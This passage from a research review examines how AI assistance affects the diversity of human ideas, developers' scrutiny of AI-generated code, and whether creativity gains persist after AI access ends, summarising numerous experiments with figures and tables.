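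Expert raters scored teams with early access to AI 0.62 standard deviations higher on creativity than teams with late access, and 0.83 higher than teams without AI. Late access brought no detectable improvement over having no AI, and access throughout was no better than early access alone.

Records of the teams' work help explain why. Teams with early access to AI had about 20 different ideas by the end of the search, compared with about four for teams without AI. The early-access teams then narrowed these down to fewer than three proposals. Teams that received AI late had about four ideas when they started selecting. They then used nearly a third of their requests to look for new ones, and submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. They had little time left to compare the new ideas with the old.

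If each idea's quality is a random draw from a normal distribution, the best of four ideas is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. A larger pool therefore helps even if the AI's ideas are no better than people's, as long as the team can recognize the best one. But the calculation treats the ideas as independent, and 20 variations on the same suggestion would help much less.

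Huang and colleagues' result is compatible with the advice to think first, since someone can write down a few ideas, ask AI for more, and only then choose. A coding agent that implements the first approach it finds is more worrying for developers, because they then have no alternatives to compare and may not want to discard working code. This concern is an inference, since the experiment didn't involve programming and studied teams instead of individuals.

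Another option is for the AI to ask questions instead of supplying ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people refined an initial idea with help from a model. Their ideas became less diverse when the model led the work or made suggestions, but not when it asked questions. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. Still, before writing code, a coding tool could easily ask a developer what else they had considered.

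### Rewards for being different

In most experiments, participants gain nothing by being original, so they may accept the AI's first suggestion to finish sooner. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether a reward would change this. In one trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial could use GPT-5 Mini as much as they liked. The researchers also randomly offered people a bonus either for writing well or for standing out from everyone else.

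AI made the texts more alike whether people could earn a bonus for originality or for quality. Among people with AI, those offered the originality bonus wrote more varied camera pitches than those offered the quality bonus. The difference was in the same direction in the story trial but wasn't significant.

Participants who wanted to be original still used AI, but they mostly kept less of its text. In a typical camera pitch, 67% of the short phrases came from the AI when the bonus was for originality, compared with 87% when it was for quality. More careful prompting seems to have mattered less than editing. In the story trial, people with the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, without a corresponding gain in diversity.

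Originality alone may not explain the difference. Jo and Raghavan told these participants that they were competing against thousands of others for a limited number of bonuses, whereas anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. Competition may have encouraged people to work harder on their own text. In another laboratory experiment, Atzori, Corazzini, Maggian and their colleagues found that incentives had only limited effects on creativity and AI use, so the kind of reward probably matters.

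This fits the idea that competition helped keep approaches varied in Kaggle's machine-learning contests. Most developers have less reason to be different, because an employer usually wants a feature that works and that colleagues can maintain. That incentive is much closer to the quality bonus. Rewarding originality may also not be enough, as with the students whose website grades partly depended on it.

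Participants with more AI experience tended to keep more of the AI's text, and their writing was more alike. They had chosen to use AI more in the past, so we can't say that experience caused these differences. But Rice Business reports that in a series of experiments on repeated work with AI, people who weren't given explicit instructions did less and less to develop ideas with it, and their creativity stopped improving. So developers who use AI every day won't necessarily learn to use it creatively.

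### How much of this applies to software?

AI may help developers more than writers to make useful work, because a program has to run, while a story can have a weak plot. In Saghi and colleagues' experiment, programmers wrote many more correct programs with Copilot than without it, but had about as many different ideas. Gains in novelty seem less likely than gains in usefulness to carry over from writing to software. However, coding agents also make unusual ideas quicker to try, and the writing experiments can't show this benefit because an eight-sentence story takes little time to try anyway.

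Many programming tasks also have only a few good solutions. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more homogenization when a task restricted the possible answers. Dolan (2026) describes their work in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, and gives improving public transportation as an example of a more restricted task than listing creative uses for a paperclip. This fits with Saghi and colleagues' finding of narrowing for algorithmic tasks but not for system design. AI might therefore reduce diversity more in a typical coding task than in an open-ended creativity test.

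But that reduction may do less harm in software, where reuse is often an advantage. If ten developers all choose the same reliable way to sort a list, they lose nothing useful, whereas readers soon tire of stories that all begin the same way. As in the photo app example, the reduction matters more when a team wants alternatives to compare.

Expertise is the hardest difference to assess, because studies in different settings disagree about who benefits.

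| Evidence | Who gained most | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Writers with low scores for divergent thinking | Ratings of short stories |
| Holzner and colleagues | Laypeople | Creativity across many tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | People who plan and monitor their thinking, through better access to information and flexibility | Creativity at work |
| Open-source Python code | Experienced developers | Saved changes and new library combinations |

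These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different abilities. An experienced programmer can score lower than a beginner on a test of divergent thinking. The studies also measured different outcomes, since nobody rated whether the experienced developers' ideas were better.

The task could also explain the difference. Almost anyone can read a three-sentence story idea and tell whether they like it, but a beginner may not realize that a suggested database will fail when thousands of people use it, so they can't benefit from the idea until they learn to check it. If so, AI should help beginners most when good ideas are scarce and easy to judge, and experts most when suggestions are plentiful and hard to judge. Software involves both, so a beginner might gain more from asking for features that would make an app fun to use, and an expert from asking for ways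 to redesign its database.

Researchers could test this by giving beginners and experienced developers the same two tasks, with and without AI, and having judges rate the results. If the two groups' gains differed by as much as the gap between laypeople and academics in Holzner and colleagues' analysis, a study of about 250 developers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on each task.

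## Does AI help make developers question their solutions less?

AI help probably makes some developers question their solutions less, especially when they trust the model or don't know a subject well enough to check its answers. The strongest evidence that people accept wrong AI answers comes from reasoning puzzles, not programming. Developers who use agents in a field they know well seem to review the agents' work closely. But finding a different solution matters more for creativity, and carefully reviewing one solution doesn't necessarily lead to another.

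People often use "over-reliance" for three responses that can occur separately. In the example of the app that loses photos when the connection drops, an AI model might suggest resending the whole photo later.

- **Accepting without checking.** The developer adds the code and never tries it on a bad connection. A test might have shown that large photos still don't get through, which would have been a reason to look for another approach.
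- **Fixation.** The developer tests the code and adjusts how often the phone tries again, but never asks whether it has to send the whole photo.
- **Not starting to think.** The developer gives the model the bug report before forming any idea of their own, so they have nothing to compare its answer with.

Testing helps with the first problem but may do little about the other two, because code can pass every test and still implement the most obvious idea.

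### Accepting an answer without checking it

AI models write fluently and sound confident, so people may not feel the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the result "cognitive surrender," adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined part of a task, such as long division, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

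In three experiments, a total of 1,372 people each solved seven short problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. The 238 people with AI got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the problems and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than people without AI (77% against 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

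The 80% figure overstates the harm. Participants without AI got more than half of the problems wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves, so many people who followed the bad advice would probably have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the AI's effect.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This could matter for creativity because developers who realize they don't know the answer have a reason to keep looking.

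At work, people also decide how much checking a task deserves. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week, 59 of them in computing or mathematical jobs. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI, mostly ChatGPT, and reported thinking critically about 59% of them.

Workers were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with about half the odds (coefficient −0.69, $e^{-0.69} \approx 0.5$). For example, a worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking would have about a 43% chance if they were one point more confident in the AI. By contrast, the odds were about 30% higher for each point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and about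 36% higher for each point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the result.

These are self-reports, and people may not notice when they've stopped thinking critically. The correlation also doesn't show that confidence caused the lack of scrutiny. People may be confident in AI mainly when a task is easy, and 55 participants said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. More worryingly, 58 said they found it hard to inspect the AI's response, often because they didn't know the subject, and 44 said they lacked time.

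### Staying with the first option

Fixation has a different explanation. The first example people see makes its features easier to think of, so their later ideas tend to include them. People can be skeptical of an example and still have trouble imagining anything different.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi et al., 2024) tested this in May 2023 with 60 people with some visual design experience. Participants had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw the same example character, which had 14 distinctive features. One group of 20 had no other source of inspiration, another used Google Images, and the third used Midjourney V4, an AI image generator. Two raters counted how many of the example's features appeared in each sketch.

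Google Images and Midjourney both increased copying. If we convert the published estimates into numbers of features, a typical sketch repeated 3.3 of the 14 features without a tool, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney. The evidence that Midjourney increased fixation is strong, but the small difference between Midjourney and Google Images could easily be due to chance.

Participants were also copying an example drawn by the researchers, not the AI, so the experiment doesn't directly show that people fixate on an AI's first suggestion. Perhaps they described the example in their prompts, or using the tool left them less time to move beyond it.

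In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed programmers using an early version of Copilot, which could show several suggestions side by side. Programmers were willing to look at more than one but tended to anchor on the first. One participant studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. Another looked for suggestions that resembled the first but fixed a particular fault. This is a sensible way to get working code, but it limits the search to variations on one idea.

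### Not starting to think

Thinking takes effort now and may not pay off later. Once developers have an acceptable answer, they have less to gain from looking for a better one. This could stop them from thinking even if they don't especially trust the AI and could easily have come up with something else.

For *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell asked 12 computer science undergraduates to write definitions in Java and choose names for them. Good names help other programmers understand what the code does, and choosing one can show a programmer that their own idea is still unclear. Each student did one task with Copilot on, one with it off, and one in which they could see its suggestions but had to type them out to use them.

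The researchers measured how unpredictable the names were using entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose name $k$. Four students named each item in each condition, so $H$ is 0 if they all chose the same name and 2 if they all chose different ones. For a component that reads and writes data, all four students with Copilot on chose "DataSource," as did all four who could only see its suggestions. The four without Copilot chose "Datum," "GetAndSet," "Manipulator" and "QueryData."

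On average, entropy was 1.04 lower with Copilot on than with it off, and 0.90 lower when students could see the suggestions but had to type them out. The difference between these two drops wasn't significant, so seeing a suggestion seems to have been enough to lower entropy, and the convenience of accepting it with one key wasn't the main cause.

Students replaced Copilot's suggested name 11% of the time. Without Copilot, they replaced the first name they typed 26% of the time, not counting names they rejected before typing. Three students said they could have improved on Copilot's names but "it just wasn't worth the effort." One of the three, who cared a lot about naming, also found working with Copilot harder because they felt they were "fighting to break free" of its suggestions.

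The names chosen with Copilot were more predictable, but not necessarily worse. In an informal comparison, one of the researchers found fewer very bad names with Copilot, but also fewer very good ones. For a game character that moves one square at a time, most students with Copilot chose "Movable," which is adequate. Students without it chose names ranging from the confusing "Move" to the much more informative "TakesSingleStep."

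Names would probably become less alike in real projects than in the experiment, where the researchers made sure everyone initially saw the same suggestions. The participants were also students making small decisions, and students may accept suggestions more readily than professionals do.

Professionals in Ribeiro and colleagues' interviews described something similar with larger ideas. They said that AI widened their options but that ideas sometimes "arrive already formed." The technical lead who used AI to list possible solutions also felt that work no longer flowed as it had. A list of finished proposals gives a developer more to choose from, but less reason to work on a vague idea that might have become something unusual.

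Some participants asked AI questions they used to ask colleagues. This may also make them question their solutions less, because a colleague is more likely than AI to ask why they want to build something. The interviews don't show how often this happens or whether the developers' solutions became less original.

Researchers can't easily observe whether someone has started thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a person who worked out the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong answer would count as surrendering, just like someone who never tried. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a fall in the time students spend on math problems as surrender, but a good explanation can also save time. Asking people to write down their first idea before they see the AI's would be a clearer test.

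### What developers do with AI code

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals each work on their own projects for an hour. The developers chose their own AI tools, most often ChatGPT. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a file or writing a prompt, and labeled those that seemed to involve a cognitive bias. They also recorded which actions the developers later undid, redid or discarded.

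Among the relevant labels, "suggester preference" includes adopting an AI's answer because it comes from a machine, and "instant gratification" means taking a quick solution despite its likely long-term drawbacks. An action could have more than one label.

| Label | Actions involving AI | Developers | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | 156 | 13 | 29.5% |
| Suggester preference | 102 | 10 | 21.6% |
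| Fixation | 76 | 7 | 43.4% |
| All actions involving AI | 808 | 14 | 29.5% |

Quick or unquestioning acceptance was more common than fixation, but developers had to undo their work more often after fixating. One professional "did not want to deal with HTML," so he asked ChatGPT for a complete dashboard and pasted in the code without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool until he got a version that ran. He seems to have skipped the review because he didn't want to think about that part of the problem.

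We can't conclude that AI caused all of this bias. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of bias in 56% of actions involving AI and, based on their totals, about 44% of other actions, but developers may have turned to AI when they were already stuck or in a hurry. The categories of bias are also broad enough to include thanking a chatbot. Using an older set of categories, the researchers found bias in 47% of all actions, compared with 46% in an earlier study of developers working without AI. The two studies involved different people and projects, but comparing them shows no sign of a large overall increase.

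The number of reversed actions isn't a good measure of creativity, either, because a developer who tries three designs and discards two will reverse a lot of work. Fixation in these sessions could also mean being stuck on the wrong explanation for a bug. One participant kept rerunning ChatGPT's code because she blamed the software environment, but the problem was an incorrect file path.

Developers also reject plenty of suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry* (2025) cites a study at the business-data company ZoomInfo, where developers accepted only about a third of Copilot's suggestions. But they could reject an autocompletion just by continuing to type, so they may not have thought carefully about the other two-thirds. According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers who had accepted a larger share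 of past suggestions tended to accept new ones more often. This may partly reflect habit, or those developers may have been getting better suggestions.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers kept a close watch on coding agents, even though agents produce a lot of code at once. The researchers observed 13 professionals using agents between August and October 2025. Nine were working in their area of expertise and reviewed every change. Three were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't always read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

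Eleven of the 13 developers were building or planning something new, and eight of those wrote the plan themselves. This suggests those eight had started thinking before the agent produced a solution. But they may have worked differently because they knew researchers were watching, and developers can fixate on their own plans just as they might on the AI's.

When developers work in a field they don't know, AI is most likely to suggest ideas that are new to them, but they are also least able to judge those ideas. They may adopt a poor idea because it looks impressive, or settle for an ordinary one because they don't know the alternatives.

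Agents have also taken on more of the work since those observations. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compared the writings of four prominent early adopters in 2025 with a survey of developers in 2026. People remained accountable for the software, but by 2026 agents were much more involved in producing it. Being accountable gives developers a reason to check the result, but they may not check it or consider other designs.

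Agents can also make it easier to explore alternatives. The early adopters used them to build rough versions of several approaches, which few developers would have had time to do by hand, and then kept the most promising one. In this case, quick answers encourage comparison, because the developer asks for several and expects to discard most of them.

### When accepting the answer makes sense

Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a more accurate system can be rational, and their own results support this. Suppose the AI gives the right answer with probability $q$, and people otherwise behave as they did in the first experiment. Their expected accuracy with AI is higher than the 45.8% they achieved alone if

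$$71.0q + 31.5(1-q) > 45.8,$$

which is true whenever $q$ is above about 0.36. The AI could be wrong more often than right and still improve people's average score. Their behavior might change if they noticed so many errors, but it's clear that a little misplaced trust can be worth the cost.

The same reasoning applies to a lot of programming. Someone who needs to convert dates between formats should probably take the standard solution, run a test and move on. They could spend the time saved on a part of the project where an original idea would be more useful. A low rate of questioning is therefore not a problem in itself. As *Think Before You Accept* (2026) explains, people rely on AI appropriately if they accept its correct output and reject its incorrect output.

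That standard isn't quite enough for creative work, because a correct answer may not be the best one available. Developers also have to recognize when it is worth looking further. Questioning everything would be nearly as unhelpful as questioning nothing, and some developers in Zhou and colleagues' study questioned the wrong things. One became so distrustful after a bad suggestion from ChatGPT that he assumed its later, correct answer was also bad.

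### Remedies and their costs

Shaw and Nave tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. In their third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The others got neither bonuses nor feedback. Everyone solved one problem without AI.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
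|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When the AI gave a wrong answer, people with the bonus and feedback rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They were also more accurate in every condition, so they seem to have tried harder in general. Compared with working alone, bad advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, against 12 for people without the bonus and feedback. Each person solved only one problem without AI, so the larger drop may not be real, but there is no sign that the incentives made the drop smaller.

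Developers already get feedback like this from automated tests, which show within seconds whether the code works. No such test shows whether a simpler or more original design was possible, so better testing should reduce unchecked errors more than it reduces fixation.

Another remedy is to make the AI slightly less convenient. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on incorrect AI advice if they had to wait before seeing it, or had to interact with it, than if they just received an explanation. In the naming experiment, however, having to type out a suggestion barely increased variety. The two experiments measured different outcomes, but comparing them suggests that a pause before the answer appears would help more than extra work afterward. A pause might suit developers who choose the easiest option, as some of Saghi and colleagues' participants did,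 but it would annoy someone who only wants to fix a typo.

In *Don't Settle for the First!*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig studied how many Copilot solutions developers should check. According to a summary of the study in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry*, encouraging developers to look past the first suggestion improved the quality of the code they adopted without making them less productive. Looking at more suggestions may not make the code more original if they are all versions of the same idea. Developers would do better to ask for an approach that differs in a specific way, such as not needing a database.

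*Think Before You Accept* considers a more demanding remedy, requiring students to justify in writing each AI suggestion they want to use in an essay. A developer who had to do this for hundreds of small code changes would soon write the same meaningless sentence every time or ask the AI to write it. It would be more practical to require a reason only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how to store users' data, and to have the developer name the best alternative they rejected.

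## Does any gain in creativity last when the AI is taken away?

Most of any gain probably disappears when the AI is taken away. In the experiments so far, people who had used AI for creative tasks and then worked alone were about as creative as people who had never had it, and some people the AI had coached did worse. The ideas of people who had used AI may also stay more alike for a while. But the longest of these experiments gave people AI for only five days, and none tested software developers.

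### Why a fall in performance isn't necessarily harm

To test whether a gain lasts, researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or alone. They then take the AI away, give everyone a new task of the same kind, and compare the two groups. Testing everyone at the start as well helps in case one group happens to be more creative. Waiting a few days or weeks before the final test also helps, since people may soon forget what they learned from the AI or recover from having relied on it.

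A more dramatic comparison is between how people did with the AI and how they did after losing it. This usually shows a fall, but a fall isn't evidence of harm. People slow down when they get off a bicycle, and nobody concludes that cycling has damaged their legs. If $\bar{y}$ is a group's average score, the two comparisons are

$$\text{fall} = \bar{y}_{\text{with AI}} - \bar{y}_{\text{after AI}}$$

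and

$$\text{lasting effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{after AI}} - \bar{y}_{\text{never had AI}}.$$

The lasting effect is positive if people keep some of the gain after the AI is taken away, zero if the AI helped only while they had it, and negative if they end up less creative than if they had never used it.

People's creativity can fall when they lose access to AI and still be higher than that of people who never had it. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), students listed unusual uses for everyday objects. Those with ChatGPT averaged 39.8 points for novelty on their last day with it and 17.6 the next day, without it. Students who never had ChatGPT averaged 14.8 and 13.0 on the same two days, so the former users were still slightly ahead.

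If AI users are less creative than the other group once the AI is taken away, they may have missed the practice that the other group got rather than lost an ability. Only a test at the start of the study can show which happened.

### Five days with ChatGPT and a test a month later

Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that tested creativity after a long delay. It involved 61 students at one university. Everyone worked alone on the first and seventh days. On the five days between, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 while the other 30 continued alone. Each day they had three minutes to list uses for an object, and as long as they liked to propose new features for a product, such as virtual reality glasses. A month after the experiment, they listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT. The people rating the answers didn't know which students had used ChatGPT.

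Students scored higher on nearly every measure of their ideas when they used ChatGPT, but they didn't become reliably better at picking their own most creative idea. Developers will need that skill if AI supplies more of the options.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its baseline once ChatGPT was taken away. In the text they report no significant differences on day 7 or day 30, but their table of statistical tests contains two, both in favor of the former ChatGPT users. The former users' product ideas were more useful on day 7 (p = 0.021), and their uses for a sponge scored higher for novelty on day 30 (p = 0.038).

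These exceptions are weak evidence of a lasting gain. The researchers ran dozens of tests, so a few were likely to come out significant by chance. The ChatGPT group had also scored slightly higher on most measures before it used ChatGPT. On the product task, it led by 0.38 points for creativity on day 1 and 0.52 on day 7, so most of its final lead was there from the start. The novelty score for the list of uses adds up the ratings of all of a person's ideas, so listing more ideas of the same quality raises the score. In a second table, apparently on a different scale, the two groups have almost the same novelty on day 30 (2.56 and 2.40).

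It would also be wrong to conclude that there was no lasting effect. With groups of 31 and 30, the margin of error on a difference between them is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{31}+\frac{1}{30}} \approx 0.50$$

standard deviations in either direction. A moderate gain or a moderate loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

More worryingly, the former users' ideas remained more alike. Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured this similarity with embeddings, where a higher score means more similar ideas.

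| List of uses | Never had ChatGPT | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, before ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Day 6, last day with ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Day 7, first day without it | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The gap on day 30 was statistically significant, and a separate count of shared strings of text also showed more overlap. But the gap was twice as large as on the day after students stopped using ChatGPT. If five days of ChatGPT had given them shared habits of thought, we would expect those habits to weaken with time.

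The day 30 result may be due to the object, because students saw a different one each day and the only one tested that day was a sponge. The former ChatGPT users may also have kept using it for other purposes during the month. A few might have asked it for help on the last test, which was a follow-up survey outside the laboratory week. That would explain why their answers scored higher on novelty and were also more alike, as they had been during the five days with ChatGPT. There is no evidence that this happened, but a supervised test with several objects would rule it out.

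The experiment found no loss of individual creativity, and it followed people for only a month. The claim in the paper's abstract that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run" therefore goes further than the data. According to Baskan, in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, the study went viral with an added warning of permanent harm to people who had recently written or brainstormed with ChatGPT.

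### When the AI coaches people instead of answering

Having AI teach people how to find their own ideas backfired in two experiments with GPT-4o, reported in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2024). Such teaching is a natural remedy to try if people keep little from using AI as a source of ideas.

The first experiment measured divergent thinking in 460 people, who had two minutes to list creative uses for each of three objects, such as a tire or a pair of pants. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One had no AI. Another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object. The third, the coached group, saw seven strategies instead, based on a brainstorming checklist called SCAMPER, and had to come up with the uses themselves. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute to clear their minds, and listed uses for a new object without AI.

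The second experiment measured convergent thinking in 640 people. They saw three words and had a minute to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "shelf," "log" and "worm," the answer is "book." For three such problems, one group had no AI, another saw GPT-4o's answer, and the coached group saw a list of words associated with each of the three words. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone worked on two new problems alone.

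| Earlier help from the AI | Later task without AI | Compared with people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ideas | List uses for an object | No significant difference in originality (p = 1.000) |
| Seven strategies | List uses for an object | Less original (p = 0.009) |
| The answer | Find the linking word | No significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.682) |
| Associated words | Find the linking word | 10.6 percentage points less accurate (p = 0.005) |

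Kumar and colleagues warn that AI help may hinder people's independent creativity. Their results support this for coaching, but not for the ideas and answers that people more often ask a chatbot for. The experiments could still have missed a small harm from ideas and answers.

The coached groups may have done badly because they had practiced only the easy part of the task. In the word task, most of the work is thinking of associations, and the AI did that for them during the coaching. The people who saw the answers didn't practice either, but they may have realized that the AI had solved the problem and started afresh when it was gone. This explanation is only a guess. The coached group did not do significantly worse than the group that saw answers (p = 0.064), and the analysis seems to treat each person's two answers as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than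 they are.

In the other experiment, people had two minutes to read seven strategies, choose one and apply it. They listed fewer ideas than people without AI, though the ideas were about as original. Once they no longer had the strategies, they listed as many ideas as everyone else, but less original ones. They don't seem to have learned the strategies well enough to use them on their own.

The coached people may have remembered the strategies just well enough to be limited by them. In the final round, their ideas were less varied than those of people who never had AI, both within each person's set of ideas and across the group. Kumar and colleagues found no such lasting effect among people who had seen ready-made ideas. This makes sense, because a strategy works for any object, whereas an idea for a tire is of little use when the next object is a bottle. If a coding tool taught every developer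 the same method for generating ideas, their solutions might become more alike even when they weren't using the tool.

The group that saw GPT-4o's ideas also can't be used to test whether a gain lasts, because it never had one. Even with the AI's ideas on the screen, the group did no better than people working alone. Those ideas averaged 3.25 out of 5 for originality, almost half a point more than the ideas the group submitted. Perhaps people wanted to use their own ideas, or didn't recognize that the AI's were better.

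Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these early experiments. People used the AI for only a few minutes and took the final test almost immediately afterward. The coaching was a block of text that they couldn't ask questions about, and in the word task it was longer than the plain answer, so it may have been distracting. A good human coach would have noticed when someone was struggling and tried something else.

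### A conversation with two coaches

*Scaffolding Creativity* (Rosenbaum, David and colleagues, 2025) tested interactive coaching. In the experiment, 105 students at a design and engineering college had 20 minutes to work out how to make libraries more attractive to young adults, using a chat window with two buttons, "Taylor" and "Alex." For 73 of the students, the buttons led to different personas. Taylor encouraged divergent thinking by expanding on ideas, and Alex encouraged convergent thinking by helping to evaluate and narrow them down. For the other 32, both buttons led to standard ChatGPT.

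Students with the two personas had more original ideas, measured by how far their ideas were from those of other students in the same condition (0.34 against 0.28). The difference was smaller when the researchers compared each student with everyone in the experiment (0.33 against 0.31). The number of ideas was about the same. Students with the personas were less inclined to say that the solution was their own.

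That last result is a reason for caution because the researchers had set Taylor to give more varied responses than usual, so some of the extra originality may have come from the model. Students could also misjudge where help came from. In the group with standard ChatGPT, 59% credited Alex more than Taylor for their creativity, even though the two were identical.

Rosenbaum and colleagues say their result qualifies the earlier warnings about coaching, and suggest that switching between personas can reduce reliance on AI. But nobody in their experiment worked without AI, either as a control group or after using the coach, and they leave whether the benefit lasts to future research. The experiment suggests that a well-designed coach can improve performance while people are using it, which is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that people did worse once their coach was gone. The obvious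 next step is to add a final task that participants do without AI.

### Giving up sooner, or keeping part of the gain

Outside creativity research, larger experiments have tested how well people solve problems after losing access to AI. Two from 2026 seem to disagree, with one finding harm and the other a small benefit.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), reports the harm. It describes three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. "Persistence" here means willingness to keep trying, not whether an effect lasts. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?" After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Everyone could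 skip a problem without penalty.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artifact of how the researchers excluded people. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. This excluded about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second experiment used a test at the start to exclude people, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

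In that second experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

The other experiment found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina replied to an email from an imaginary boss. They used a short report to work out why a business was in trouble and propose a solution, and about half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterward, everyone answered questions without AI. Among people with less education, those who'd had the assistant did 0.17 standard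 deviations better than those who hadn't. Among more educated people, the difference was 0.07, which could be chance. The assistant had improved the two groups' original replies by 1.24 and 0.83 standard deviations, so little of the gain remained.

| | Liu, Christian and colleagues | Cruces and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | Many short problems | One business problem |
| Afterward, without AI | New problems of the same kind | Questions about the same business problem |
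| What would help in the final test | Practice in solving problems | Understanding or remembering the answer |
| Payment for good answers | No | Yes, up to about $18 |
| Delay before the final test | None | None |

The studies probably disagree mostly because their final tests differed. Cruces and colleagues asked people to name the root cause of a problem that the assistant had often just explained to them. The benefit appeared only on that question, not on the multiple-choice questions about the report. People can repeat an answer they have just copied, but copying answers is poor preparation for solving a new problem. Cruces and colleagues make the same distinction, and call the effect "carry over" instead of learning because nobody had to solve a new problem.

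Payment may matter too. When Liu, Christian and colleagues took the AI away, people had no financial reason to keep working on fractions, whereas people in Argentina could still earn money by trying. The fractions may also have felt more tedious after ten minutes of instant answers.

Both experiments tested people immediately, so delay can't explain why their results differ, but testing later could change either result. Someone annoyed at losing the AI may be willing to do fractions again by the next morning, and someone who remembers the root cause of a café's troubles may have forgotten it by then.

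Cruces and colleagues did find that effort mattered. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent a relatively long time on the task did much better on the final questions than those who finished quickly, although both groups had written about equally good replies to the boss. They chose to spend longer, just as others chose to ask for hints, so they may have been more motivated or interested from the start.

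*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* by Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describes a similar pattern in two studies of board games. Participants solved a puzzle from Connect Four or Othello with help from GPT-5.5, which had access to the best next move, and then solved similar puzzles alone. Those who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better afterward (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked it for a solution tended to do worse (−0.22). Li and colleagues don't claim that either habit caused the difference.

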